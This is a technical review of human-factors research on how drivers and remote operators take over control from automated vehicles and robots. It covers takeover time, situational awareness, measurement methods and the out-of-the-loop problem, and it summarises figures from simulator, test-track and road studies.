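# Takeover Time and Situational Awareness When Humans Assume Control from Automation

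## Takeover, situational awareness and how both are measured

Takeover is the passage of control from an automated system to a person. For example, it happens when a car steering itself along a motorway reaches a stretch without lane markings, or when a driverless vehicle stops at a building site missing from its map. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, ask how many seconds the person needs before acting and how good their situational awareness is at that moment. Situational awareness means perceiving what is in the scene, understanding what it means and anticipating what will happen next. Most of the measurements come from drivers in simulators.

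Suppose a delivery robot reaches a pavement that contractors have fenced off for the afternoon. It stops and sends a request over the mobile network, and the control centre's software connects it to an operator in another city, who a moment earlier was dealing with a different robot on another street. She sees a few camera images, but she does not know whether the kerb is low enough to drive down, whether buses use the road beyond it, or how many people are waiting behind the robot to get past. She has to find out some of this before she can act sensibly.

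Automated cars stop for similar reasons. *Evaluation of Teleoperation Concepts to solve Automated Vehicle Disengagements* (Brecht, Gehrke and colleagues, 2024) cites an analysis of 2,629 cases in which an automated car's system stopped driving, reported to California's motor vehicle department for December 2020 to November 2021. Faulty object detection caused 708 of them and path planning 669. A remote operator can in principle solve both kinds of problem, but not a broken actuator, which caused 137 cases.

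### The takeover sequence

A takeover has five steps. The system issues a takeover request by sound, light or vibration. The person then shifts attention from whatever they were doing to the road or the camera view, works out what is going on and why the request came, makes a first deliberate input, and needs more time to stabilise, which means to control the machine smoothly. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, describes the intervals as overlapping. The order can also change, since a frightened driver may well brake before understanding the situation.

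Researchers agree that takeover time starts at the request, but they disagree on when it ends. The international standard ISO 21959 puts the end at the start of manual driving, and Liang and colleagues found two interpretations of that phrase in the literature. Some researchers stop timing when the driver is physically ready, with hands back on the wheel or a finger on the button that activates manual driving. Others wait for the driver's first deliberate input, which they usually record as the moment when the steering wheel passes 2 degrees or the brake pedal passes 10 per cent. One source for these thresholds is *Take over!*, a 2013 simulator experiment by Gold, Damböck and colleagues that gave drivers five or seven seconds to respond.

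The choice matters because people take about the same time to reach for the wheel whatever the scene, as two of the experiments in the review showed. The movement is probably close to a reflex, so its timing cannot be used to measure how long a person needed to understand the traffic. From here on, takeover time means the time from the takeover request to the person's first deliberate control input.

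That definition is also imperfect. A startled driver can jerk the wheel past 2 degrees without deliberating, while a driver who takes over on a straight, empty road and holds the lane may not pass the threshold for some time. Laboratories also use different criteria, sometimes within one project. The simulator study in the UK Department for Transport's *Regaining Situational Awareness as a User in Charge* (2025) ran at two universities. At University College London, drivers took control by pressing a pedal or turning the wheel more than 5 degrees. At Loughborough, they had to say "Ready to drive", and a researcher then pressed a button. The London drivers generally took longer to reach the right speed afterwards, which could be due to the simulators or the two ways of taking over, but the difference between the sites was not conclusive. Differences like these are a reason to be careful with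 any overall figure, such as the mean of 2.72 seconds that Zhang, de Winter and colleagues drew from 129 studies in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*.

The time budget is the time that the system gives the person: from the takeover request to the moment when the system stops controlling the vehicle or the vehicle reaches the hazard. Distance and speed often fix it. A car at 100 km/h covers 27.8 metres a second, so a request 200 metres before a closed lane leaves 7.2 seconds. Liang and colleagues write the budget as a sum:

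Time budget = takeover time + takeover buffer

If the driver's first input comes after 3 seconds, 4.2 seconds remain for braking or changing lane. A designer sets the buffer in the equation in advance, to allow for slow drivers and for errors in predicting how slow they will be. The buffer differs from the time actually left over, which researchers can calculate only after the takeover.

Running out of the time budget doesn't always lead to a crash. Under the United Nations rules for automated lane keeping systems, which drive a car within its lane on motorways, the car brings itself to a safe stop if the driver doesn't respond within 10 seconds. The delivery robot at the fence has already stopped, so its operator faces no countdown. If she is slow, the customer and the people behind the robot have to wait, but her mistakes can have worse consequences.

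Stabilisation time runs from the takeover until the person controls the machine as well as someone who had been in control throughout, so measuring it requires a comparison with continuous manual driving. According to the Department for Transport, a 2014 eye-tracking study by Natasha Merat and colleagues found that drivers needed about 40 seconds to regain adequate and stable control. In a later simulator study, drivers commuted in an automated car for a week. They swerved and varied their speed during the first ten seconds of manual driving despite a minute's notice, which many had spent finishing what they were doing.

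### Levels of automation

What a person has to do in a takeover depends on the job the automation has left them. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the standard vehicle engineers use, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. Levels 2, 3 and 4 matter most for takeover.

At Level 2 the system steers and controls speed at the same time, within the conditions it was designed for. The driver watches the road throughout and steps in when the system gets something wrong.

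At Level 3, the system does all of the driving under the conditions it is designed for, and the person does not have to supervise it. The person must still be able to drive, and must respond to a request to take over or to an obvious failure, such as a burst tyre.

At Level 4 the system does all the driving and deals with its own failures and limits, stopping somewhere safe if necessary. Nobody has to respond to the system, so a person who takes over does so to finish the trip.

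The standard covers motor vehicles on roads, so it does not cover pavement robots. But a robot that stops by itself and waits for help works much like a Level 4 vehicle.

### Remote driving and remote assistance

A person at a distance can help such a vehicle in two ways. In remote driving, the person steers, accelerates and brakes in real time. SAE International gives the example of a campus delivery vehicle that breaks down and parks at the roadside, after which a person drives it back to its yard by wireless link. In remote assistance, the person supplies information or advice, and the vehicle keeps control of its own motion. In SAE's example, a vehicle stops for an object in its lane that seems too large to drive over. A remote assistant sees through the cameras that it is an empty bag and tells the system to proceed.

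*Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles in Public Road Traffic* (Shi, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) proposes distinguishing remote assistance from remote driving by how the vehicle uses the operator's input, rather than by the controls on the operator's desk. Automated driving software senses the surroundings, plans a path, and then acts on the steering and brakes. The operator is assisting if the vehicle uses the input only for sensing or planning, and driving if the input goes to the controllers or actuators. For example, an operator who turns a steering wheel to show how she would get round an object is still assisting if the vehicle uses the movement only as a hint about the object.

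Some methods are hard to classify as either remote driving or remote assistance. Brecht and colleagues count it as remote driving when an operator draws a trajectory that the vehicle then follows, and as remote assistance when she sets waypoints that the vehicle checks before planning its own trajectory. At the fence, the operator would be assisting if she marked a route round it for the robot to check and follow, but driving if she took the robot down the kerb with a joystick. Direct control of a robot's movement is usually called teleoperation, though writers on road vehicles often use that word for both remote driving and remote assistance.

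The distinction affects how much a person has to know. An assistant identifying the bag needs the answer to one question, whereas a remote driver needs to know most of what a driver in the seat would. The assistant has more to do, however, when her answer sends the vehicle somewhere it would not have gone by itself. The vehicle may then ignore an object it had detected, and Shi and colleagues hold that she must keep watching until it is back within the conditions it can handle.

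### Situational awareness and its critics

One of the most cited definitions of situational awareness comes from the human-factors engineer Mica Endsley, who divided it into three levels in 1988. These are unrelated to the levels of driving automation. At level 1, perception, the operator sees a fence, a kerb and a woman with a pushchair. At level 2, comprehension, the operator realises that the fence closes the whole pavement and that the robot is standing in the only gap. At level 3, projection, the operator expects the woman to reach the gap within a few seconds, so that reversing now would put the robot in her way. An operator who has only reached level 1 can still press a button promptly, so a short takeover time does not prove awareness.

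Neville Stanton, Paul Salmon and their colleagues object to this model, arguing that awareness belongs to the people and the equipment together, and that no single member of the system has or needs all of it. The robot's map may include the height of the kerb, the operator knows what a builder's fence is, and a colleague at the next desk may remember that the same street was closed yesterday. Each piece has to reach whoever needs it in time. If they are right, an operator loses marks on a memory test for not knowing things that she could have read off the screen.

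Defenders of Endsley's model reply that a map file stores the height of a kerb without understanding why it matters, and that somebody has to understand this before the robot moves. For takeover, the dispute mainly affects what to measure. The number of seconds a person needs is a property of that person, so situational awareness keeps Endsley's meaning from here on. The objection to her model is still a good reason to check what information the display holds before deciding how much an operator must remember.

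### Measuring awareness

Takeover research has no standard method for measuring situational awareness. Endsley's method is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). The experimenter freezes the simulation partway through and asks the participant about the scene, for example where the nearest car was, whether it was closing in, and what it was about to do. The experimenter checks the answers against the simulator's records, so the score does not depend on how aware participants think they were. But the freeze interrupts the task, and the method cannot be used in real traffic. Critics also say that it misses how perception changes from moment to moment, and that the questions narrow people's attention to whatever the experimenter chose to ask about. Each freeze also measures awareness at only one instant, so the experimenter has to freeze the scene at several different delays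 to find out how awareness builds up after a takeover request.

The Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART) is a questionnaire in which participants rate how well they could divide their attention, understand the situation and predict events. It is cheap and works outside the laboratory, but a driver who never noticed a motorcycle has no reason to give a low rating. In the Department for Transport study, participants also drove by hand for 30 seconds before filling in the form, so their ratings could include what they had noticed after taking over.

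Eye tracking continuously records where people look and for how long. Some experiments have found that drivers whose gaze ranges more widely over the road after a takeover request score higher on situational awareness. In the UK study, drivers mostly looked at the road and the speedometer and rarely checked their mirrors, which suggests that they knew little about the traffic behind them. But gaze recordings cannot show how a person interpreted what they looked at. A driver who looks at the instrument panel for a long time, for example, might be reading the reason for the request or searching for it.

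The remaining source of evidence is behaviour: steering, lane position, speed, and the time left before a collision. Behaviour can be evidence of comprehension when the scene calls for a particular action, so the UK researchers had drivers take over either at roadworks, where they should slow down, or as congestion cleared, when they should speed up. But a driver can slow down just because the car in front does, and someone with almost no awareness may drive well on a quiet road. A poor takeover can also score well. As Liang and colleagues point out, hard braking lengthens the time to collision and so improves one common score, but it also jolts everyone in the car. In the UK study, some participants had short takeover times but kept using their phones as they began to drive.

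### Warm and cold takeovers

The results of all these measures depend on what the person was doing before the request. A takeover is warm if the person was already watching the scene and cold if they were not. Both can happen in remote operation. Shi and colleagues separate help that an operator gives because the vehicle requested it from help that she gives because she was monitoring the vehicle and saw a problem coming. The operator who was monitoring starts warm, while the one who answers a request usually starts cold, unless she already had that vehicle on her screen.

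In a car, the level of automation is a rough guide to whether the person is following the driving before a takeover. A Level 2 driver should be. A Level 3 user may not be, because the standard requires them only to notice a request to take over, as a person notices a ringing telephone without having listened for it. But SAE International defines roles, not behavior, so a Level 2 driver who has stopped paying attention is still classed as the driver, despite being as unprepared as someone reading a book. Human-factors researchers describe such a person as out of the loop, meaning that they neither control the machine nor follow what it does. Even people who keep watching lose track of some things under automation.

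People who take over without having watched the road differ in how much they already know. A driver who looks up from a book knows which road they are on and roughly how fast the car was going when they looked down, and can feel it braking. A remote operator who has never seen the street starts with only the camera images and whatever text came with the request.

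## What people lose track of while automation is in control

When automation can no longer handle a situation, drivers who have been using it often react later and less smoothly than drivers who were steering all along. Pilots and control-room staff have the same difficulty, which researchers call the out-of-the-loop problem. People lose the feedback from their own actions, watch instead of deciding, trust the machine too much, and turn to other things. These causes often occur together, and experiments only partly separate them.

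### Lost feedback and passive watching

A driver who turns the steering wheel sees the road swing across the windscreen and feels the car lean. Because she knows how far she turned the wheel, she can also tell how the car is responding and, for example, whether the road is slippery. When the car steers itself, she still sees and feels the turn but has no movement of her own to compare it with.

Automation seems to affect where drivers look. As a car moves forward, drivers follow points on the road ahead with their eyes. *Drivers use active gaze to monitor waypoints during automated driving* reports that drivers under automation looked further ahead and followed each point for a shorter time than when steering. Its tentative explanation is that people who are not steering are less certain where the car is heading, and look further ahead to compensate.

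Watching instead of deciding probably does more harm. In *The out-of-the-loop performance problem and level of control in automation* (1995), Endsley and E. O. Kiris gave people a navigation task and an expert system, a program that helps with decisions or makes them. They varied how much control people kept, and then the expert system failed. People with low situational awareness took longer to decide after the failure, and how much awareness people lost depended largely on how much control they had kept. Endsley and Kiris considered lapses of attention, overconfidence in the machine and changed feedback, but concluded that the most likely explanation was the shift from active to passive processing. Choosing a route requires working out why the alternatives are worse, so someone who only watches a program choose may know the route without knowing the reasons, which they need when the program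 stops.

In 2014 Linda Onnasch and colleagues pooled 18 experiments, from fields such as aviation and process control, that each compared at least two degrees of automation. The degree is higher when the machine does more of the work of gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The researchers calculated a rank correlation, Kendall's tau, between the degree of automation and each outcome. Tau is +1 if the outcome always rises with more automation, −1 if it always falls, and 0 if there is no consistent trend.

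| Outcome as automation increases | Experiments | Mean rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Manual performance after it fails | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situational awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload that people reported | 12 | −0.24 |

More automation therefore helped with routine work and hurt recovery from failure. The 1995 navigation experiment is one of the clearer cases. The degree of automation had a correlation of −0.84 with both manual performance after the failure and awareness. Onnasch and colleagues call this pattern the lumberjack effect, after the saying that the higher trees are, the farther they fall.

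The harm was greatest when the machine went from analysing information to choosing the action. In the six experiments that crossed this boundary, the correlation for recovery was −0.90, but only two of the six measured recovery. A car that steers and controls its own speed is well past the boundary, because it chooses the actions and carries them out.

The correlations show the direction of the effect but not its size, so they cannot be converted into seconds of delay. Awareness fell with more automation in five of the eleven experiments that measured it, showed no trend in four, and rose in two. One of the two was Endsley's own experiment with D. B. Kaber, *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), in which people with more automation also reported a higher workload.

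The participants were students in 14 of the 18 experiments. In a reply to Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such experiments can predict how people perform in complex workplaces, which they think differ in kind from simple ones. If they are right, experiments with drivers are better evidence about cars than the pooled correlations are.

### Trust, and looking without acting

After half an hour of faultless automation, a driver has little reason to expect a failure. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) studied drivers in this situation on a Swedish test track. Volvo employees supervised a car that steered itself and kept its distance behind another car at up to 70 km/h. After 30 minutes, the car in front swerved out of the lane, revealing an inflatable car or a full garbage bag about three seconds ahead. In two of the three experiments, the automation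 neither braked nor gave a warning, so the driver had to act. Of the 76 drivers in those two experiments, 21 hit the object while looking at it.

As a precaution, the researchers reminded drivers to watch the road when they looked away too much. They also gave the 60 drivers in the last experiment classroom training on the system's limits about a week beforehand, and required half of them to keep their hands on the wheel. Of the 30 drivers who had to hold the wheel, 9 crashed, compared with 12 of the other 46.

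Failure to notice the object does not fully explain the crashes. In *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021) used video to time each driver's responses. The object came into view briefly from the crest of a hill, about 11 seconds before the car reached it. Drivers who said afterwards they had trusted the automation to handle the object showed surprise more than 7 seconds before reaching it, as did drivers who had not trusted it. But the median trusting driver began to steer 1.1 seconds before the object, compared with 1.9 seconds for the median distrustful driver. All 21 drivers who crashed had high trust. Nearly half of them never steered, and almost all said they had expected the car to act.

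Pipkorn and colleagues attribute the delay to what drivers expect the car to do. An object in the road looks larger as the car approaches, and a driver in control acts when it grows faster than she expects. A driver who thinks the car is about to brake or steer by itself tolerates more growth before she becomes alarmed, and with three seconds left, that may be too late. In terms of Endsley's three levels, these drivers had perceived the object, and an eye tracker would have recorded them as attentive, but they projected an avoidance manoeuvre that the car was never going to make.

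Misplaced trust probably doesn't fully explain the crashes. Drivers rated their trust after the event, and hitting the object may have changed their answers. More than half of the high-trust drivers avoided the object. The drivers who crashed had also looked at the road less just before the object first came into view (about 70 per cent of the time, against 86 per cent for the others), so some of them may have had less warning.

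*Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, a simulator study, found a similar gap between seeing and acting. Drivers supervising a Level 2 system made their first relevant manoeuvre later than drivers steering by hand, and came closer to a collision. The study also found one difference in how soon drivers first looked at a hazard, but describes it as possibly due to chance.

### Attention to another task

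Some drivers stop watching the road altogether. According to the review *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014), people who do something else while using either system have less situational awareness than in manual driving. Adaptive cruise control manages speed and distance but leaves the steering to the driver. Highly automated driving gives people more opportunity to do other things, because they don't have to watch the road to keep the car in its lane. It is less clear how often drivers do other things when they are supposed to be supervising. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes earlier findings as mixed, with some studies reporting many more glances away from the road.

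*Takeover performance according to the level of disengagement during automated driving* (Gallouin, Wang and colleagues, 2022) compared four levels of driver engagement. Forty people each completed 16 short motorway drives in a simulator. Every drive ended in an emergency that left them 4.2 seconds on average to brake or change lane. In some drives they watched the road and had to notice the emergency without a takeover request. In the others they received a request while watching the road, playing a fast word game on a tablet, or lying back with their eyes closed.

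Each condition had about 160 drives. Drivers who watched the road had 24 collisions when they received a request to take over and 48 when they did not. Among the others who received a request, the tablet players had 27 collisions and the people with closed eyes had 40. So people who had not seen the road for minutes, but were told when to act, had fewer collisions than people who had watched it throughout and were not told.

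Watching the road may still help. Drivers braked first in 96.5 per cent of takeovers, and braking takes less understanding of the surroundings than choosing a safe lane. Participants also knew that an emergency would end each drive, and the drives lasted only two to four minutes, so they had little time to become complacent. The drivers with closed eyes were lying in seats tilted back by 40 degrees, so some of their extra collisions may have come from the longer reach to the wheel. The experiment could not separate this effect from drowsiness or from not having seen the road.

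### When automation did not slow drivers

Pipkorn, Tivesten and Dozza (2022) repeated the Swedish swerve test with takeover requests in *It's about time! Earlier take-over requests in automated driving enable safer responses*, and nobody crashed. Thirty-three people rode in a car that appeared to drive itself but was controlled by a hidden driver in the back seat. They could read or use a tablet, and received a takeover request either 9 or 18 seconds before the car would have reached the inflatable car. Another 15 people used adaptive cruise control, steered throughout and received no request, so the comparison is with partly automated driving, not fully manual driving.

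On average, the drivers with cruise control began to steer around the object 2.8 seconds before reaching it. Drivers given the 18-second request began earlier, at 3.2 seconds. Those given the 9-second request began at 2.5 seconds, slightly later than the cruise control drivers, but the difference may have been chance. By contrast, in the simulator experiment by Gold and colleagues, drivers steered 0.86 seconds later than manual drivers after a five-second request and 1.47 seconds later after a seven-second one.

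The difference is probably due to when the request came. In most simulator experiments it comes when the hazard appears, so the measured delay includes the time drivers spend putting down a phone, looking up and reaching for the wheel. On the test track the request came at least six seconds before the swerve. By the time the object appeared, every driver had hands on the wheel and had switched the automation off with two buttons, so they started from nearly the same position as the drivers with cruise control.

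The request also removed the belief that had caused trouble in the earlier study. All but one of the 33 drivers said they had understood that they would have to avoid the object themselves. Drivers with cruise control had no reason to think otherwise, since their system could not steer. This may explain why they also did well without a warning.

Some drivers had still missed the object while the automation was in control. All 15 drivers with cruise control had spotted it from the hill, but only 12 of the 16 with the early request and 6 of the 17 with the late one had. Missing it had little effect because the track had no other traffic and the drivers could easily steer round the object once they saw it. It might have mattered more on a busy motorway.

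Some drivers were much slower than average. Three who got the early request needed ten seconds or more to switch the automation off, and one of them had both feet on the seat and was using a phone and a notebook. Pipkorn and colleagues think these three would probably have reacted too late, or even crashed, with only nine seconds.

Adaptive cruise control can itself make drivers slower to brake. When it failed without warning in an earlier experiment, its users braked later than drivers with ordinary cruise control, who had no reason to expect the car to brake for them. A comparison with manual driving might therefore have shown a larger effect of automation. The fairest reading of the Chalmers result is that a driver who gets the request early enough and knows they must act can do about as well as one who has been steering.

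### An outdated picture or none

Even the drivers with their eyes closed remembered the motorway from earlier, but the operator who connects to the delivery robot at the fence has no memory of the street to draw on.

None of these experiments compared people who had an outdated picture with people who had none. An outdated picture saves time because most of it is usually still true. A driver with four seconds to act has no time to find the lanes again, but they are where she remembers them. She does not know which part of the picture has changed, though. If she remembers that the lane to her left was empty before she opened her book, she may move into it without checking. The operator has no such memory, so she has to look. The Swedish crashes show that people can keep a wrong expectation even while looking straight at the evidence against it.

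Whether it is worse to have no picture of the situation or an outdated one probably depends on how much time there is. In a moving car, having no picture is likely to be worse. When a robot has already stopped safely, the operator has time to look, and an outdated picture could do more harm if it leads her to skip looking. She may still have an outdated picture if she helped the same robot on the same street that morning. But unlike the drivers who crashed, she has been asked for help, so she has less reason to expect the machine to solve the problem by itself.

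## How long drivers take to resume control of a car

In experiments, drivers take control of an automated car an average of 2.72 seconds after the takeover request. Zhang and colleagues calculated this mean from 520 group averages in 129 experiments with 4,556 participants. They measured from the request, or from the hazard if the car gave no request, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button.

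The group averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, partly because the experiments gave drivers very different tasks. In one of the quickest, drivers took 0.87 seconds to brake when a conspicuous red stop sign appeared. In the slowest, drivers had no reason to hurry because the car counted down 60 seconds to the end of automated driving, and they took over about 20 seconds into the countdown.

### What changes the time

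Zhang and colleagues used three methods to find out what makes takeovers faster or slower. They compared pairs of conditions within the same experiment, such as drivers who were holding a phone and drivers who were not. These comparisons are good evidence of cause, but each drew on only 4 to 17 experiments. The researchers also correlated 18 features of the experiments with all 520 average takeover times. This used much more data, but some features tend to occur together, which makes it hard to tell which of them matter. The researchers therefore fitted a statistical model that estimated the effect of each feature while holding the others constant.

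The model predicts the logarithm of takeover time, so each feature multiplies the time instead of adding to it. The model gives a baseline of 2.15 seconds for a common experimental set-up: a Level 3 car, an urgent situation, a request that includes sound, no other traffic to consider, and a driver who is looking at another task with both hands free. Holding a device multiplies this time by 1.26, to 2.71 seconds.

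| Change | Average difference within experiments | Difference in the model |
|---|---|---|
| More time available, or less urgency | +1.35 s | +1.28 s |
| Holding a device | +1.33 s | +0.56 s |
| Doing a visual task with hands free | +0.29 s | +0.20 s |
| Other traffic to consider | +0.49 s | +0.43 s |
| Sound in the request | −1.41 s | −0.51 s |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s | not included |

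The time available has the largest effect in the model and the second largest within experiments, slightly behind whether the request includes sound. The model and the within-experiment comparisons give different sizes for the effect of holding a device, but in both it is much larger than the effect of looking at a screen. In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues found that drivers needed more time to move their arms from the task to the controls than to notice and understand the request. Tasks that occupied only drivers' hearing or memory made no significant difference. Drivers who closed their eyes took 1.19 seconds longer than alert drivers with nothing else to do, though few experiments tested this.

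Drivers respond about 0.6 seconds sooner to a takeover request than when they must notice the hazard themselves. Light alone works poorly, since a driver looking at a tablet may miss it. Drivers responded 1.41 seconds faster to requests that used sound than to requests that used only light, and the difference was the same for vibration, but no more than five experiments made either comparison. Once a request reaches the driver, its exact form matters less. Liang and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment in which Yoon and colleagues tested every combination of light, sound and vibration on drivers watching a video. The drivers took 2.18 to 2.42 seconds with one signal and 1.88 to 2.05 seconds with two, and a third signal did not make them any faster. Indicating the hazard's location did not shorten takeover time either, but Zhang and colleagues point out that it might still help drivers choose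 a better response.

Practice lowered the overall average of 2.72 seconds. Drivers were a second faster on their second takeover, and about half a second faster when they could anticipate the request. In 92 of the 129 experiments, the same people went through several conditions, so many of the recorded takeovers were not their first. A driver who gets a takeover request for the first time in months would probably take longer than average.

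Age had no consistent effect on takeover time, even in experiments that compared people in their twenties with people aged about seventy. Older people react more slowly, but they may make up for this by taking over promptly even when there is no need to hurry, or by becoming less absorbed in other tasks. Liang and colleagues compare two experiments that loosely fit this explanation. Older and younger drivers were equally fast in urgent situations. When the situation was not urgent and everyone was reading, older drivers took 4.33 seconds and younger drivers took 3.61.

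### Why people act faster when they have less time

Zhang and colleagues explain the effect of urgency by distinguishing how fast a driver can intervene from how fast she wants to, as Summala did in a 2000 review of how quickly people brake in ordinary driving. A driver with 20 seconds to spare can sensibly check her mirrors and move her seat forward before she touches the controls. Her takeover time is long because she prepared carefully, while a driver who brakes after one second may have had no choice.

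Part of the effect probably comes from how researchers collect the data. If a car reaches the obstacle five seconds after the request, no recorded takeover time can exceed five seconds. The averages are too low because they leave out drivers who never responded. Shorter time budgets are likely to exclude more slow drivers.

Drivers tend to take over more slowly when they have more time, but the effect levels off at some point. In a 2024 experiment that Liang and colleagues cite, drivers given 3, 7, 11 and 15 seconds took over after 2.07, 2.98, 3.47 and 3.08 seconds, respectively. In another experiment, takeover times were almost the same with budgets of four and seven seconds, and in a third, drivers with the longer budget were slightly faster. Because the effect is only a tendency across many experiments, a designer cannot rely on a given driver to respond faster when the car requests a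 takeover late.

### Faster takeovers are often worse

The standard example is Gold and colleagues' 2013 experiment, in which drivers travelling at 120 km/h took over after 2.10 seconds with a time budget of five seconds, and after 2.89 seconds with a budget of seven. Although drivers with the longer budget took over later, they had 4.1 seconds left for the manoeuvre instead of 2.9. Zhang and colleagues list this experiment among several in which drivers under time pressure responded quickly but braked or steered dangerously hard. They conclude that designers should not necessarily aim for a low takeover time, and would do better to give drivers enough time, for instance with longer-range sensors.

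In a 2015 Stanford University experiment included in Liang and colleagues' review, 27 people rode in a simulated car at 72 km/h. The automation gave a spoken warning and switched off two, five or eight seconds before a bend where construction had closed a lane. Most participants were watching the road because they had nothing else to do. Three of the nine people given two seconds strayed out of the lane between the traffic cones, while everyone given five or eight seconds stayed inside it. The two-second group also moved the steering wheel much more.

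Five seconds was enough for safety in this experiment, but it did not feel comfortable. On a ten-point scale, drivers rated their comfort at an average of 3.2 with two seconds, 5.2 with five and 8.7 with eight. Nine people in each group is also too few to detect an accident that would happen to one driver in fifty. Since these drivers were already watching the road, five seconds is probably too short for a driver who has to put down a book first.

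### How much time to give

Researchers who have tested different time budgets recommend anything from 5 to 15 seconds. Liang and colleagues tabulate 11 such experiments and suggest several reasons for the spread, including differences in traffic, speed and the definition of a good takeover. The choice of budgets to test is another reason, because in eight of the 11 experiments the researchers recommended the longest budget they had tried, or a longer one. An experiment that compares four seconds with seven can show that seven is better, but it can't show that seven is enough.

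For the ten experiments with usable times, Liang and colleagues subtracted the takeover time from the recommended time budget. Takeover took 2.65 seconds on average, which left a buffer of 6.00 seconds. By these figures, drivers should have more than twice as long to deal with the situation as they need to make their first input. Six seconds is more likely to be too short than too long, because the recommended budgets have the weakness just described.

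In the same review, Liang and colleagues hypothesize that takeover outcomes follow an inverted U, improving as the time budget grows beyond the driver's takeover time, then peaking and slowly getting worse. They also describe experiments that would test this. There is good evidence for the initial improvement. They note that a 2019 review by McDonald and colleagues also reports that the time budget influences both takeover time and outcomes.

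The evidence for the decline after the peak is weaker and of a different kind. A driver who gets a request long before anything happens may treat it as a false alarm, and waiting is inefficient. Liang and colleagues include comfort and satisfaction in the outcome and expect safety to stay high after the peak, so most of the decline would be in how drivers feel about the takeover. That decline may not hold for everyone, because the older people in one experiment preferred 45 seconds to 15.

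No fixed time budget suits everyone if the best one depends on the driver and the road, so Liang and colleagues want cars to predict each driver's takeover time before issuing a request and to add a buffer. Sensors could detect whether the driver's hands are near the wheel and where the driver is looking. The buffer is harder to set, because a driver who needs longer to take over is probably in a more difficult situation and needs more time afterwards too.

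### Simulators, test tracks and roads

Only 5 of the 129 experiments that Zhang and colleagues analysed used a real car. People in a simulator know that they cannot get hurt, which may make them slower to respond. Simulator realism had no significant effect in the model, but the most realistic category combined the 5 real cars with 40 simulators on moving platforms. The result is therefore weak evidence that drivers take the same time on real roads as in simulators.

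Road data appear to show much faster takeovers. Liang and colleagues calculated an average takeover time of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers that Favarò and colleagues reported in 2019. The cars came from four manufacturers, whose averages ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. Liang and colleagues take the gap between 1.14 and 2.72 seconds as a sign that real cars and simulators give different results.

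The gap may have more to do with the drivers. Companies that test automated cars usually employ trained people to watch the road from the driver's seat, so these drivers were likely already paying attention when they took over. In the experiments, groups who had to monitor a Level 2 system averaged 2.14 seconds, compared with 2.80 for groups using Level 3 or above. The road figure therefore probably reflects how quickly alert employees take over, and is a poor guide to how long someone who has been reading would need.

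Drivers can also be very slow to take over in real cars. On the Swedish test track, three drivers took ten seconds or more to switch off the automation.

The Department for Transport attributes an often-quoted on-road average of about three seconds to a 2017 study by Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton, but the figure may not come from road driving. Claims Journal (2017) describes an article the pair published that year as an experiment with 26 people in simulated driving at 70 mph. Zhang and colleagues also credit them with a 2017 review in which 87 published takeover times averaged 2.96 seconds.

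Simulators are probably more reliable for comparing conditions than for measuring exact takeover times. If holding a phone slows drivers in a simulator, it is likely to slow them on a motorway too, though the delay may differ.

### From the first input to full control

Natasha Merat and colleagues reported that drivers took about 40 seconds to stabilise their control of the car, roughly 15 times the average takeover time. Researchers have since tried to find out what drivers do between takeover and stabilisation.

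*Takeover Times in Highly Automated Driving (Level 3)*, by Kuehn, Vogelpohl and Vollrath, timed each stage separately. The study put 60 people aged 20 to 76 in a simulator without a moving platform, on a simulated German motorway at 120 km/h. One group drove by hand, a second monitored the automation, a third read newspaper articles on a tablet, and a fourth played Tetris, which the researchers chose because people find it hard to stop. After about five minutes, the automated car issued a takeover request and kept driving until the driver switched the automation off. The manual drivers received a warning at the same point.

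The researchers reported how long it took 90 per cent of each group to reach each stage, which is more useful for safety than an average. Ninety per cent of the Tetris players had looked at the road after 3 to 4 seconds, had their hands on the wheel and feet on the pedals after 6 to 7 seconds, and had switched the automation off after 7 to 8 seconds. They had glanced at a mirror and the speedometer after 12 to 15 seconds. Ninety per cent of the monitoring group had their hands on the wheel after about 2.5 seconds.

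Kuehn and colleagues treat glances at the mirror and speedometer as a sign that drivers are becoming aware of the traffic around them. If they are right, some drivers switched the automation off several seconds before they knew what was behind them. But the distracted drivers glanced at most five seconds later than people who had been driving by hand. Many manual drivers therefore also took a while to look, perhaps because they had checked their mirrors before the warning or saw no need to. Up to five seconds is a better estimate of the delay caused by automation than the full 12 to 15.

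The distracted drivers did not brake later than manual drivers when something critical happened immediately after the takeover request, and they did not follow other cars more closely. They drove somewhat more slowly, which Kuehn and colleagues interpret as caution. Collisions and near misses were about as common as in manual driving. However, the car had already been braking automatically to keep its distance, so drivers relied less on their own quick reactions than they would in a car whose automation switches off immediately.

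A longer warning helps with some parts of driving more than others. In a simulator experiment at Nottingham, 16 people took over after either 5 or 50 seconds' notice, with or without a tablet game beforehand, and then drove by hand for a minute. They controlled their speed better and were more aware of the situation after the longer notice, and also when they had not been playing. But those who had not played kept their lane less well for the first ten seconds. The game may have kept the players more alert than sitting and watching, but an experiment with 16 people is too small to confirm this.

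How long stabilisation takes therefore depends on what the researcher measures, since steering, speed and heart rate may settle at different times. The Department for Transport's experiment also had no group that drove by hand throughout. Almost half of the London drivers swerved in the congestion scenario even when they had no other task. Some had complained that the simulator's steering felt too light or too stiff, so automation may not have caused the swerving.

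### The slow tail

Averages hide the drivers who are most likely to crash. Takeover times cannot fall below zero, but a few people are very late, so the times bunch at the lower end and trail off in a long tail above. Statisticians often describe such data with a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of the times follow the familiar bell curve. Anyone who knows the mean m and the standard deviation s, a measure of how far the times spread around the mean, can work out the rest:

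σ² = ln(1 + s²/m²)

μ = ln(m) − σ²/2

99th percentile = e^(μ + 2.33σ)

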